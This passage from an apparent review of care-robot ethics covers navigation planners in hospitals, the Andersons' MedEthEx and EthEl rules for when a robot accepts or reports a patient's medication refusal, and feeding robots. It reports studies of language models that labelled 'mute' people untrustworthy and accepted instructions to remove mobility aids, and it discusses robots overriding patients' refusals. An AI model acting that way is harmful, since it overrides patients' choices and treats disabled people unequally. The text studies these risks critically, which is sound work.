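The simulation could not show whether SafeDQN recognises severe illness. Taylor and colleagues collected 689 video clips from YouTube, many from television series such as *Untold Stories of the E.R.* They sorted the clips into severe and less severe cases with the same people-counting software used to calculate the score, and do not report checking these labels against the patients' diagnoses. The results therefore show that the robot can avoid busy scenes.

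Busy scenes often involve severely ill patients, but not always. A stroke patient waiting alone on a trolley would score very low, and a cheerful crowd of relatives could score high. Because the formula multiplies movement by the number of people, six staff standing still during a delicate procedure would score zero.

Short staffing makes the error worse. If only two nurses are free to treat a patient who needs six, the score falls to a third of what it would be with all six, other things being equal, and the robot becomes more likely to drive past. Robot traffic would then increase around a patient who already gets too little attention. A department could avoid some of these mistakes by giving the robot the triage nurse's severity category and using video only to detect sudden changes. But this would give a delivery robot access to medical data, which raises the privacy problem that Boch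 and colleagues describe.

The simulation also simplifies the map by keeping patients still, while in a real department a quiet corner can become a resuscitation area within a minute. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that blocked views, noise and privacy rules make cameras difficult to use in real departments, and they planned to test a physical robot in a medical training centre.

### Care-centred value sensitive design

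SafeDQN's designers decided in advance that respectful driving meant keeping away from severely ill patients. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026), a master's thesis from Delft, Landuyt instead began by asking care workers and engineers what they expected of a robot. Landuyt worked on software for the TIAGo, a wheeled robot with arms, at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch robotics company. The robot's task in the study was to carry goods and waste through corridors.

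The thesis builds on value sensitive design, a method in which designers identify the values of the people a technology affects and take them into account from the start. The method doesn't specify which values matter. Aimee van Wynsberghe's care-centred version takes four from care ethics, in particular from the philosopher Joan Tronto. They are attentiveness (noticing a need), responsibility (taking it on), competence (meeting it well) and responsiveness (checking how the other person reacts). Responsiveness implies that a robot can complete its task and still give poor care if its behaviour doesn't depend on how the person responds.

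In van Wynsberghe's six-step method, designers describe the care practice, analyse its values, describe the robot, analyse the practice with the robot in it, compare the two situations and make recommendations. Landuyt found that engineers got stuck between the third and fourth steps because the method has no step for building the robot. The engineers cared about patients but had no way of turning that concern into software. One said of patients' experience, "Because you cannot measure it, it is difficult to take into account."

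Nurses and engineers also used the same words differently. Nurses took "attentiveness" to mean reading a patient's body, while engineers took it to mean that a sensor had detected something. "Responsiveness" meant that the patient felt heard, according to the nurses, but engineers used it to mean that the machine confirmed a button press with a click or a light. A specification calling for a "responsive robot" could therefore have satisfied the engineers but not the nurses.

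To bridge the gap, Landuyt used a hierarchy that leads from a value to a norm and then to a technical requirement:

- Responsiveness became legible movement, so the planner had to show people where the robot was about to go.
- Attentiveness became giving priority to people over objects, so the planner's costs had to depend on how close people were.
- Justice became adaptation to each place, so the software had to allow different settings.

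The hierarchy makes the engineers' reasoning easy to check, and a nurse can object to any line of it. It also shows how much of the nurses' aim gets lost. They wanted patients to feel heard, and although a robot that signals its route clearly is easier to be around, those signals do little for a patient who is trying to tell it something.

### How the yielding planner chooses a path

Landuyt compared two planners. Nav2, the standard one, is used on many robots and treats people much like other obstacles. Social Momentum is designed to make clear early which side the robot will pass on. It tends to steer the robot away from people in advance, so it is the yielding planner of the two.

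Every 0.05 seconds, the yielding planner generates 250 possible paths for the next three seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost is a weighted sum:

*J* = *w*_goal·*C*_goal + *w*_safe·*C*_obs + *w*_social·*C*_momentum.

*C*_goal measures progress towards the destination, and *C*_obs measures the danger of hitting something. *C*_momentum depends on how the robot and a person move around each other. For each of them, the planner multiplies the position relative to the midpoint between them by the sideways part of the velocity, then adds the two products. The sign of the sum shows on which side they will pass, and its size shows how clear this is.

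Suppose the robot and a person face each other four metres apart, each two metres from the centre. If the person walks straight ahead, the result is −0.2 when the robot drifts to its left at 0.1 m/s and +0.2 when it drifts to its right at the same speed. If the robot keeps switching between left and right, the sign keeps changing, as happens when two people in a corridor step the same way several times. The planner rewards paths that keep the sign and penalises those that change it.

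Landuyt also deliberately made the robot less capable. The TIAGo can slide sideways without turning, which is quick but gives people no clue where it will go next. The planner therefore allowed only movements in which the robot turns first, as a car does, and capped its speed at 0.4 m/s.

### Weights hidden in the code

In the code that Landuyt had taken over, the weights were fixed numbers in the middle of the program, although in the formula they look like settings a hospital could adjust. Progress towards the goal had a weight of 2.0. Passing consistently on one side had a weight of −11.0, with the minus sign making it a reward, and changing sides carried a flat penalty of 10 points. Changing any of these numbers meant finding and rewriting the line that contained it.

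These numbers matter because they determine how far the robot will go out of its way for people, yet nobody at the company, and no nurse or patient, had chosen them. Landuyt argues that wherever a design method gives engineers no guidance, they end up using the defaults of existing software. Here the default happened to favour passing politely, but in standard planners it usually favours short travel times.

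The simulator had a similar limitation. Its animated people appeared on the screen, but the robot's laser scanner could not detect them, so Landuyt had to write a program that sent their positions to the planner.

Landuyt concludes from the two weights, 11 for passing and 2 for progress, that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency. This would be true only if both terms had the same scale. The passing term is a distance multiplied by a speed, in square metres per second. If the progress term is the remaining distance in metres, an engineer could rewrite the program in centimetres without changing how the robot moves. The passing weight would become 0.0011 and the progress weight 0.02. By the same reasoning, the robot would then value efficiency 18 times as much as politeness.

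A better measure of a term's importance is how much it can change the score among the paths the robot can choose. At 0.4 m/s, the robot can cover at most 1.2 metres in three seconds. If the progress term is in metres, driving straight to the goal is therefore worth at most 2.4 points more than standing still. A single change of side subtracts 10 points and forfeits the reward for consistency at that moment. Landuyt is therefore probably right that consistent passing dominates, although the ratio of 5.5 does not show this.

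A hospital trying to check its own robots would have the same problem. Publishing the weights would help, but staff couldn't interpret them without knowing the units and typical size of each term. It would be more useful to state the trade-off in terms people can judge, such as how many seconds the robot will lose to avoid changing sides in front of someone.

### Smoother, longer and closer to people

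Landuyt tested both planners in a simulated hospital corridor. The main scenes were a busy hallway, a narrow pass, and an emergency in which a nurse rushes towards the robot while another person comes up from behind.

| Measure | Standard planner | Yielding planner |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk, busy hallway and narrow pass | about 12–14 m/s³ | about 3–4 m/s³ |
| Path irregularity, narrow pass | about 1.2 | about 1.5 |
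| Distance from people | generally larger in the busy hallway | often less than 0.45 m |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a high value means abrupt starts and stops. Landuyt used 5 m/s³ as the limit for comfortable movement. The yielding planner stayed under this limit, while the standard planner far exceeded it.

Path irregularity is the length of the robot's path divided by the straight-line distance to the goal. Based on the figures for the narrow pass, a delivery 20 metres away would require a path of about 24 metres with the standard planner and 30 with the yielding one. At 0.4 m/s, the extra six metres take 15 seconds. This is the efficiency lost for smoother movement, though part of the loss may be unrelated to politeness. The standard planner had a map of the whole building, while the yielding one planned only its immediate surroundings and had trouble with walls.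 Landuyt attributes some of its inefficiency to this technical weakness.

More worryingly, the yielding planner often brought the robot within 45 centimetres of people, which researchers on personal space call the intimate zone. A frail patient may find a smooth robot at 40 centimetres more frightening than a jerky one at a metre. The cost function allows such close approaches because closeness is only one term in the sum, and a good score for consistent passing can offset it.

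However, the simulated people followed fixed paths and kept walking even when they were about to collide with the robot. Real people would usually have stepped aside, so the simulation probably exaggerates how close the robot would come to them. It also can't show how much of the collision avoidance people would have to do, which was one of the main questions about a delivery robot.

### Which planner people preferred

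Landuyt showed pairs of short videos to 20 people, including care workers, managers, engineers, support staff and a doctor, and asked which planner they would install permanently. According to the thesis, hospital staff preferred the standard planner because it was predictable and kept to its lane, and found the yielding one erratic. Care-home staff preferred the yielding planner because they saw its early curve as attention to residents who could not react quickly. In the emergency scenario, both groups preferred the yielding planner. Landuyt concludes that no single driving style can suit every setting.

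This would fit what Mutlu and Forlizzi found on the wards they studied, but the thesis's data support only part of it. An appendix lists the choices of 16 of the 20 participants.

| Scene | Care homes: standard–yielding | Hospitals: standard–yielding | Clinics and disability care: standard–yielding | All: standard–yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hallway | 4–3 | 5–1 | 3–0 | 12–4 |
| Narrow pass | 6–1 | 5–1 | 3–0 | 14–2 |
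| Emergency | 1–6 | 1–5 | 0–3 | 2–14 |

Most of the care-home participants chose the standard planner in both everyday scenes. They were somewhat more open to the yielding planner in the busy hallway, but with groups this small, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about a third of the time. Even if the four missing participants all worked in care homes and all chose the yielding planner, six care-home participants would still have chosen the standard planner in the narrow pass, compared with five for the yielding one.

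The comments from care-home staff may still describe something real. Someone can appreciate the yielding robot's attention to residents but choose the other robot for a crowded corridor. However, the votes don't show that hospitals and care homes need opposite robots. Two of the six hospital participants were also robotics engineers, and only one participant overall was a patient.

The votes did depend strongly on the situation. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the standard planner for the busy hallway and the yielding one for the emergency. A predictable robot is useful when everyone is walking at a normal pace, since people can plan around it. When a nurse is running, staff want the robot out of the way, and stopping in the middle of the corridor makes it an obstacle. If larger studies confirm this, a robot may need to adapt more to changing situations within a building than to differences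 between buildings.

### Comfort around a real robot

In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) asked pedestrians to rate their comfort after walking near a real robot. People watching a video don't feel a machine coming towards them. The study tested two planners based on the social force model, in which the robot is attracted to its destination and repelled by people and walls.

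The second planner also used the projected time to collision, which is the distance between the robot and a person divided by the speed at which that gap is closing. Suppose two people are each four metres from the robot. One stands still while the robot approaches at 0.4 m/s, which leaves ten seconds. The other hurries towards the robot, so the gap closes at 2 m/s, which leaves two seconds. A planner that uses only distance treats both people the same, although the second has much less time to react.

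Pedestrians found the planner with the time measure more comfortable, but the robot was slower with it. They were even more comfortable when a human steered the robot by remote control, and their ratings suggest that smoother movement was the reason.

This supports Landuyt's decision to measure jerk and shows that the trade-off between comfort and speed also exists outside simulation. The votes for the jerkier planner don't necessarily contradict it, because Jafari and colleagues asked people how they felt as they walked past the robot, while Landuyt asked mostly staff which robot they wanted at work. Staff may accept a less comfortable robot if they can predict it and it delivers on time. Patients, who gain less from a punctual delivery, might choose differently.

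The pedestrian study was about pavements, so a hospital can't simply copy its settings. Two seconds may be enough for a healthy adult to step aside, but not for someone with a drip stand. A hospital robot that used time to collision would need a longer margin for people who move slowly, and would have to recognise them.

### Settings for hospitals and care homes

Landuyt used the findings to give separate advice for each setting. In hospitals, the robot should keep a constant speed and stay in its lane, leaving others to adapt. In care homes, it should slow down near people and give way to them, on the assumption that they can't give way to it. The general idea is sensible, but the details are not ready for use.

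The chapter gives contradictory advice on how far a robot should stay from people. Its main table of guidelines recommends a small margin in hospitals and a large one in care homes, but a later passage recommends the reverse. An engineer who followed the later passage would let the robot pass closest to care home residents, who are the least able to step aside.

For care homes, the guidelines also prioritize stopping over steering around people. But Landuyt reports that care-home staff disliked the standard planner because it stopped and waited, which they saw as failing to respond to residents.

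The recommended average speed for hospitals is above 0.8 m/s, at least twice the cap on the yielding planner in the tests. Doubling a robot's speed quadruples its energy in a collision, and people who found the robot acceptable at 0.4 m/s may not accept it at 0.8 m/s. A hospital would have to test the higher speed before relying on these preferences.

A safer design would take closeness out of the weighted sum and make a minimum distance from people a constraint, with a fallback for narrow corridors, such as pulling over to the wall and waiting. For emergencies, the robot would need another rule that puts clearing the way first. It could recognise an emergency partly by how fast staff are moving, as SafeDQN does, but it would sometimes miss an emergency in which staff move slowly, or make way for someone hurrying for another reason. A button that lets staff send the robot out of the way would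 be a useful backup.

Landuyt recommends that companies search inherited software for hidden weights before writing any new code, and decide explicitly what a robot should do when its sensors fail. Both are cheap compared with building the robot. Landuyt also proposes a slider that would let care staff shift the robot's behaviour between urgency and comfort while it is running, so that they make this choice instead of a programmer who has never seen the ward. The slider would need testing because, as with the robot that lifts patients, a small change in a weight can have no effect or a large one.

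Staff would still control the slider, and they benefit most from quick deliveries. A resident who wants the robot to keep further away would have to persuade a staff member to change the setting.

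## Medication robots and the patient who refuses

Care-home residents can usually avoid a delivery robot if they dislike how it drives, but a medication robot is meant to approach them. Its owners will probably judge it by how many doses people take. That measure doesn't distinguish a resident who has thought about a drug and decided against it from one who forgot, so a robot gets a perfect score if it persuades both to take the pill.

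*Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) summarises the international code of ethics for nurses, under which patients may refuse any treatment, and nurses should respect that choice and provide the information needed to make it well. Nurses should also consider whether a cognitive or emotional impairment is affecting the decision. A robot needs a more exact rule for when to accept a refusal, remind the patient again or notify a clinician. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, worked on such rules for more than a decade.

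### Learning a rule from four refusals

JEREMY, an early program described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), adds up people's expected happiness. The user rates each affected person's pleasure or displeasure from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds the results.

Suppose a robot pressures a woman into taking a pill. She is very likely to be somewhat displeased (−0.8), while her daughter and her nurse are very likely to be somewhat pleased (+0.8 each). The total is +0.8, so JEREMY recommends pressuring her if leaving her alone scores zero. Most ethicists reject this kind of theory because it allows benefits to other people to outweigh one person's rights.

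The Andersons drew on the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, in Philosophy Now, gives the example of a promise, which can be broken if keeping it would cause great harm. Ross relied on intuition to resolve conflicts between duties, and the Andersons wanted a computer to extract a rule for resolving them from the intuitions of ethicists.

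Their program MedEthEx advises a health worker whose competent adult patient has rejected a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score for three of the four principles of medical ethics:

- Non-maleficence runs from −2, if the option will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent such harm.
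- Beneficence runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, for the patient's quality of life.
- Respect for autonomy is −1 for trying again. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise.

To make a fully autonomous decision, a patient must understand the situation well enough. They must also be sufficiently free of outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and of internal constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

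The program learned from four cases. The scores below appear in the order of the list.

| Patient | Try again | Accept | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, convinced that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
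| Refuses simple surgery for a large facial growth, out of depression in the doctor's view | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule consistent with every example. The program starts with a rule under which any action is preferable to any other. It then raises the minimum score differences step by step until the rule excludes the wrong answers, which are the same four cases with the actions swapped. If the rule now also excludes a right answer, the program adds another clause to cover it.

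Let *N*, *B* and *A* be one action's lead over the other in non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Leaving out minimums that every case meets, the learned rule prefers the first action if at least one of these clauses holds:

1. *A* ≥ 3
2. *N* ≥ −1, *B* ≥ −3 and *A* ≥ −1
3. *N* ≥ 1 and *A* ≥ −2
4. *B* ≥ 3 and *A* ≥ −2

In words, the worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or lose a large benefit. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, this dilemma has 18 possible cases. The rule accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. For the other nine, it gives these answers:

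| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Full autonomy therefore works as a constraint, since no amount of harm justifies a second attempt at persuasion.

### A missed dose, hour by hour

MedEthEx only advises a human, whereas EthEl (Anderson and Anderson, *ETHEL*, 2008) applies the rule to elderly patients' medication and acts on the result. A doctor enters the time the dose is due, the greatest harm from missing it, the greatest benefit from taking it, and how many hours each takes to develop. The scores change as those hours pass. EthEl first decides whether to remind the patient. If the patient ignores the reminders, it then decides whether to notify a human overseer. In the rule, notifying the overseer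 replaces trying again.

In an invented example, a woman declines a heart tablet and EthEl treats her refusal as less than fully autonomous. The harm rises steadily to level 2 over eight hours, and the lost benefit rises to level 1.

| Hours after dose was due | Notify | Don't notify | Difference (*N*, *B*, *A*) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Don't notify |
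| 1 | +0.25, +0.125, −1 | −0.25, −0.125, +1 | 0.5, 0.25, −2 | Don't notify |
| 3 | +0.75, +0.375, −1 | −0.75, −0.375, +1 | 1.5, 0.75, −2 | **Notify** |
| 8 | +2, +1, −1 | −2, −1, +1 | 4, 2, −2 | **Notify** |

The choice changes after two hours, when the difference in harm reaches 1 and clause 3 applies. If the drug's greatest harm were 1 instead of 2, the choice would change after four hours. For a drug that does some good but causes no harm when missed, EthEl would never notify anyone, because the difference in benefit would never exceed 2 and clause 4 requires 3.

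The ethicists' judgments don't support a mark as precise as two hours. The training cases used whole-number scores, so they show only that the robot should wait when the harm is 0 and act when it is 1. Any switching point between those scores fits the cases equally well, which in this example means any time in the first four hours. The program arrived at two hours because it raised its minimums by one whole point at a time. For a drug where hours matter, a doctor should set the deadline directly.

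The autonomy score is a bigger problem. If the woman's refusal is fully autonomous, not notifying the overseer scores +2, the difference in autonomy is 3, and clause 1 prevents EthEl from notifying anyone, even after eight hours. Whether EthEl reports her therefore depends on a single point, which it has no good way to set. The doctor's entries describe the drug but don't record why the patient refused it.

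The same point complicates reminders. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, describe EthEl with a score of +2 for not reminding a patient called Edith. They add the three scores for each action. At first, reminding totals −1 and silence totals 2, so the robot stays silent. Later, reminding totals 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the robot reminds her. But MedEthEx's clauses don't add scores across duties. Under clause 1, a score of +2 for silence would mean the robot never reminded her. EthEl could remind anyone only on the assumption that a missed dose is not a fully autonomous choice. That assumption is reasonable for a patient who may have forgotten, but not for one who has just refused.

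### The robot's own needs

EthEl also treats notifying a third party as no more intrusive than talking to the patient again. A patient might well disagree, and the Andersons' later robot distinguishes between the two. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) give a small humanoid robot called Nao seven duties and six possible actions. One duty is to stay ready for use, mainly by charging its battery, which makes technical efficiency part of the ethical rule. The table shows the scores at one moment, leaving out three duties on which every action scores zero.

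| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do the patient good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Remind** | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind the patient. Adding the scores would leave reminding, charging and seeking a task tied at −1, so the learned rule evidently ranks the promised reminder above charging the battery. Notifying reduces the patient's autonomy twice as much as warning the patient first. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report using the method in a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

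AZoRobotics writes that if a patient could not survive without a drug, Nao might insist that the patient take it or report the refusal to an overseer. Most people would probably want that for a confused patient. But in MedEthEx's first training case, a man refuses a drug that would probably save his life, and the correct answer is to accept his refusal.

### Whether duties fit on one scale

Anderson and Anderson (2014) used clauses instead of a weighted sum because, as they write in *GenEth*, they had earlier proved linear weights insufficient to capture the relationships between the duties. Two of the training cases show this. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Accepting the religious patient's refusal requires 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. Trying again with the cancer patient requires 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, or 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Together they require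 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

However, this result depends on the scoring. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would give the right answer in all 18 cases, and nothing in medicine or ethics makes +2 the correct score. Clause 1 is still the safer design because it would keep protecting fully autonomous refusals if someone later added a third level of harm, whereas the weighted sum could start overriding them.

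A more basic objection is that values can't be turned into numbers. Lucas and Comstock illustrate it with a man who arrives fifteen minutes late for a friend's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. The friend would be right to take offence, even if the man offered more. But they don't think the objection is decisive, because patients can rate their pain from 1 to 10 when a doctor presses them. They also point out that any attempt to build ethics into a machine faces this difficulty, including one based on the theory they prefer, a form of utilitarianism.

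The learned rule avoids part of the problem because it only checks whether each difference reaches a minimum, without adding harm and autonomy scores together. Someone still has to decide how much harm counts as "some", and the rule's output can change at that threshold.

### Whose judgments train the rule

The correct answers for MedEthEx came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus. Patients and nurses had no part in choosing them. This matters most in the case of the man with the facial growth. The doctor is convinced that the man is refusing surgery because he is depressed, and that surgery could transform his life. The scores already reflect the doctor's view, but the patient might reply that other people's reactions are the problem, and that the doctor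 is calling him depressed because he disagrees.

Robohub presents a similar scenario, in which an elderly woman called Annie refuses her medication from a home-care robot, and asks readers how the robot should respond. The article argues for consulting potential users because academics, engineers and lawmakers dominate the discussion. A reader poll could reveal disagreements that a small group of ethicists would miss, though it can't settle what is right.

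Four cases are also very few. Anderson and colleagues consider this a strength because the rule learned from them covered the other 14. But a hospital ethics committee could fill in a table of all 18 cases in an afternoon, without machine learning. The method is more useful when there are too many combinations to list, as with Nao's seven duties, but four examples would then leave far more cases uncertain.

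GenEth, the Andersons' later program, is meant for such larger problems. It starts with no duties. An ethicist describes a case, says which features matter and to what degree, and names the better action. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicist then has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases, use a finer scale or change one of the answers. Detecting these contradictions is probably GenEth's most useful function, because it makes experts explain a difference they had only sensed.

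Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules by asking five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on each question. But 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%.

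The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refusals of treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area. This reply is hard to reconcile with EthEl, whose rule for reporting patients comes from this same dilemma.

Their more general reply is that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. The limit on decisions is sensible. The claim about agreement is plausible for simple reminders, but the test gives little support for extending it to a patient who has said no. Their stronger point is that an engineer can trace each decision to a clause, and each clause to the cases behind it. If the robot reports someone wrongly, its owners can find the judgment responsible and correct it.

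All these answers also assume that the patient is a competent adult. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, which affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. One intended use is medication reminders. Such a patient may understand one drug well and be confused about another, so a single autonomy score would sometimes be wrong.

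### What people think of a robot that overrides

Soares and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a similar conflict. Their participants read about Lena, who looks after a woman at home in 2035. The patient has a physical illness and no cognitive problems, and she refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. The researchers randomly varied three things, which produced eight versions of the story:

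- Lena was either a human nurse or a nursing robot.
- She described either the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of not taking it.
- She either respected the refusal or told the patient that she would have to take the medicine.

Soares and colleagues excluded 317 of the 841 participants for leaving more than half the answers blank or failing an attention check. The remaining 524, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, rated Lena on scales from 1 to 7. The last column gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that Lena's decision accounts for once the other factors are set aside.

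| Rating | Respected refusal | Put health first | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | **5.16** | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| Warmth | **4.88** | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competence | 4.83 | **5.14** | 0.016 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | **5.37** | 0.013 |

Lena's decision had a large effect on warmth, a moderate one on moral acceptance and only small ones on competence and trustworthiness. The effect on trustworthiness depended on her wording. Overriding the patient raised her trustworthiness rating from 5.01 to 5.54 when she spoke of benefits, but the decision made no difference when she spoke of harm.

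People found the robot's decisions as acceptable as the nurse's and rated the two equally competent and trustworthy, but they held the robot less responsible (3.30 against 4.44). Participants weren't asked who should bear the rest of the responsibility. A care home would need to know this before letting a robot overrule anyone.

An earlier series of studies by Laakasuo and colleagues, summarised by Soares and colleagues, used a harsher story in which the carer could medicate the patient by force. People found this less acceptable from a robot than from a human. The tolerance for robots in the newer experiment may therefore not extend to physical force.

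The samples and the story limit what a designer can conclude. Only 11.5% of the participants had ever needed home care, so most were judging a situation they had not experienced. The two versions of Lena also differ in tone, since one says that she respects the decision and the other gives an order. Some of the difference in warmth may come from the rudeness, and a robot that rejected a refusal more gently might lose less warmth.

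If a company adjusted its robot's wording to raise trust ratings, these results would push the company towards a robot that talks about health benefits and then does not accept a refusal. Counting doses taken would push it the same way. The company could easily take the agreement between the two measures as proof of a good design, although people found this behaviour less acceptable and much colder. If all four ratings counted equally, respecting the refusal would score 1.54 points higher in total, so the choice of measure decides the result, as it did for ROBODOC.

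A rating of how trustworthy a robot seems is also a poor guide to whether patients can safely rely on it. A patient whose robot never accepts a refusal may learn to throw the tablet away and say she took it. The robot would then record more doses, but her doctor would know less about what she actually takes. Evaluations would be more useful if they checked whether patients tell the robot the truth about missed doses, and counted a refusal as a success when the doctor learns of it and the reason for it.

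Soares and colleagues also recommend trying to understand why a patient refuses. If the heart tablet makes the woman dizzy, the doctor may be able to change the dose. But the doctor would not learn about the dizziness from EthEl, whether it chose to notify or to wait.

### When a language model decides

Unlike EthEl, a large language model could ask the woman why she doesn't want the tablet, follow up on the dizziness and write a note for the doctor. It can also respond to reasons that no programmer listed in advance. But if the model also decides whether to accept her refusal, the care home loses an explicit rule whose four clauses anyone can check against 18 cases. The model has no such list of clauses, and it may answer differently when the same refusal is worded differently.

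In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (*International Journal of Social Robotics*, 2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem, Masoumeh Mansouri and Martim Brandão examined how language models would direct robots. They gave models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Llama and Mistral, written descriptions of people and of robot tasks. Models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". Models also accepted instructions for a robot to take away people's mobility aids.

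The models gave written answers without a robot involved, and they are older than those a care home would buy in 2026, so the results don't give a failure rate for current systems. They do identify a specific danger for medication robots. Suppose a woman who cannot speak refuses her tablet by shaking her head, and the model gives her judgment slightly less weight because of her disability. If that lowers the autonomy score for accepting her refusal from +2 to +1, the Andersons' rule would have the robot report her instead of leaving her alone. The bias would be hard to notice because the report would look like concern for her health.

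Some commercial products already put fixed limits on the AI that conversation can't change. Berlinger and colleagues (2026) describe ElliQ, a companion robot that looks like a desk lamp. It can keep track of a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, but it can't access financial data even if the user asks.

A medication robot could divide the work in a similar way. The language model would talk to the patient and record her reason for refusing in her own words. An explicit rule would determine what happens next, and the strongest step it could trigger would be notifying a clinician. While she is well, the patient could agree which missed drugs the robot may report and to whom. Such an agreement would work badly for a patient whose condition changes quickly, and a nurse would have to review it from time to time. But the robot would not have to estimate how autonomous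 the patient is each time she refuses.

The care home could test the language model before using it. Staff would write out refusals for all 18 of MedEthEx's cases, then repeat each one with a single change, such as the patient's disability, accent or religion. If changing a detail irrelevant to the decision alters the model's account of the patient's reasons or understanding, the home should not let the model's assessment influence who gets reported. The home would need to repeat the test after every update to the model.

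## Feeding robots: speed, independence and the user's choice

A feeding robot is usually an arm with a fork or spoon, mounted on a table or wheelchair. It is used by people who cannot easily bring food to their own mouths, for example because of a spinal cord injury or multiple sclerosis. A patient may not want the medication a robot brings, but people who use a feeding robot generally want the food. They may, however, want it at a different pace or in a different way than its designers chose.

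Feeding robots that work well could help some people stay in their own homes. *A Community-Centered Design Framework*, an early paper in this field, notes that needing help with activities such as eating, bathing or dressing is the most cited reason people move into assisted living or an institution.

### One bite from plate to mouth

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a robot that splits each bite into separate steps, starting with the user's choice of food. The arm moves above the plate and sends a live picture to the user's phone or tablet. The user taps a piece of food, then picks one of three possible outlines of it offered by the software. A robot that chose the food itself would be more efficient, taking less time and requiring fewer taps. But deciding what to eat next is part of having a meal,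 and users may not want to give it up.

The software then selects one of seven ways to skewer the piece. Engineers measure this step by the share of attempts that end with food on the fork. But the user also has to get the food off, and the angle that makes a piece easy to skewer can be awkward for someone who can't open their mouth wide. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) tests the function and comfort of a new feeding utensil separately. It first shows that a robot can pick up, carry and release food with the utensil, then tests the utensil's comfort with four residents of a home in Virginia.

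Next, the arm moves to where its camera can find the user's face, then carries the fork to the mouth in a straight line. This step is measured by the time it takes and the share of bites that arrive where the user can eat them. The user may care more about whether the fork comes from below the eyeline or blocks the view. *Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Bhattacharjee, Sadigh and Srinivasa, 2022) presents this step as a trade-off between comfort and efficiency, and gives Pareto-efficient weights for the two for food of different shapes. Some users lean forward to take the bite, but others can't move their necks, so the robot has to put the fork inside their mouths.

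The robot also has to offer each bite at the right moment. Delay is easy to measure, but even a prompt bite is unwelcome when the user is in the middle of a sentence. Commercial feeders required the user to trigger every bite. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) points out that this is inconvenient when eating with others and difficult for people with cognitive disabilities. A robot can wait for an open mouth instead, but people also open their mouths to talk. In *WAFFLE* (2025), 15 people tried three methods, and the table shows how many found the timing appropriate.

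| Setting | Fixed interval | Open mouth | Wearable sensors that detect chewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Eating in company | 13 | 11 | 13 |

In company, a simple timer did slightly better than waiting for an open mouth, though a difference of two people means little.

The last step is withdrawing the arm. Going straight back to the plate for the next piece is fastest, but a user who is talking to someone may want the arm out of the way. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) argues that a robot at a shared table has to fit in with the conversation as well as the eating.

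### The 2020 study of autonomy

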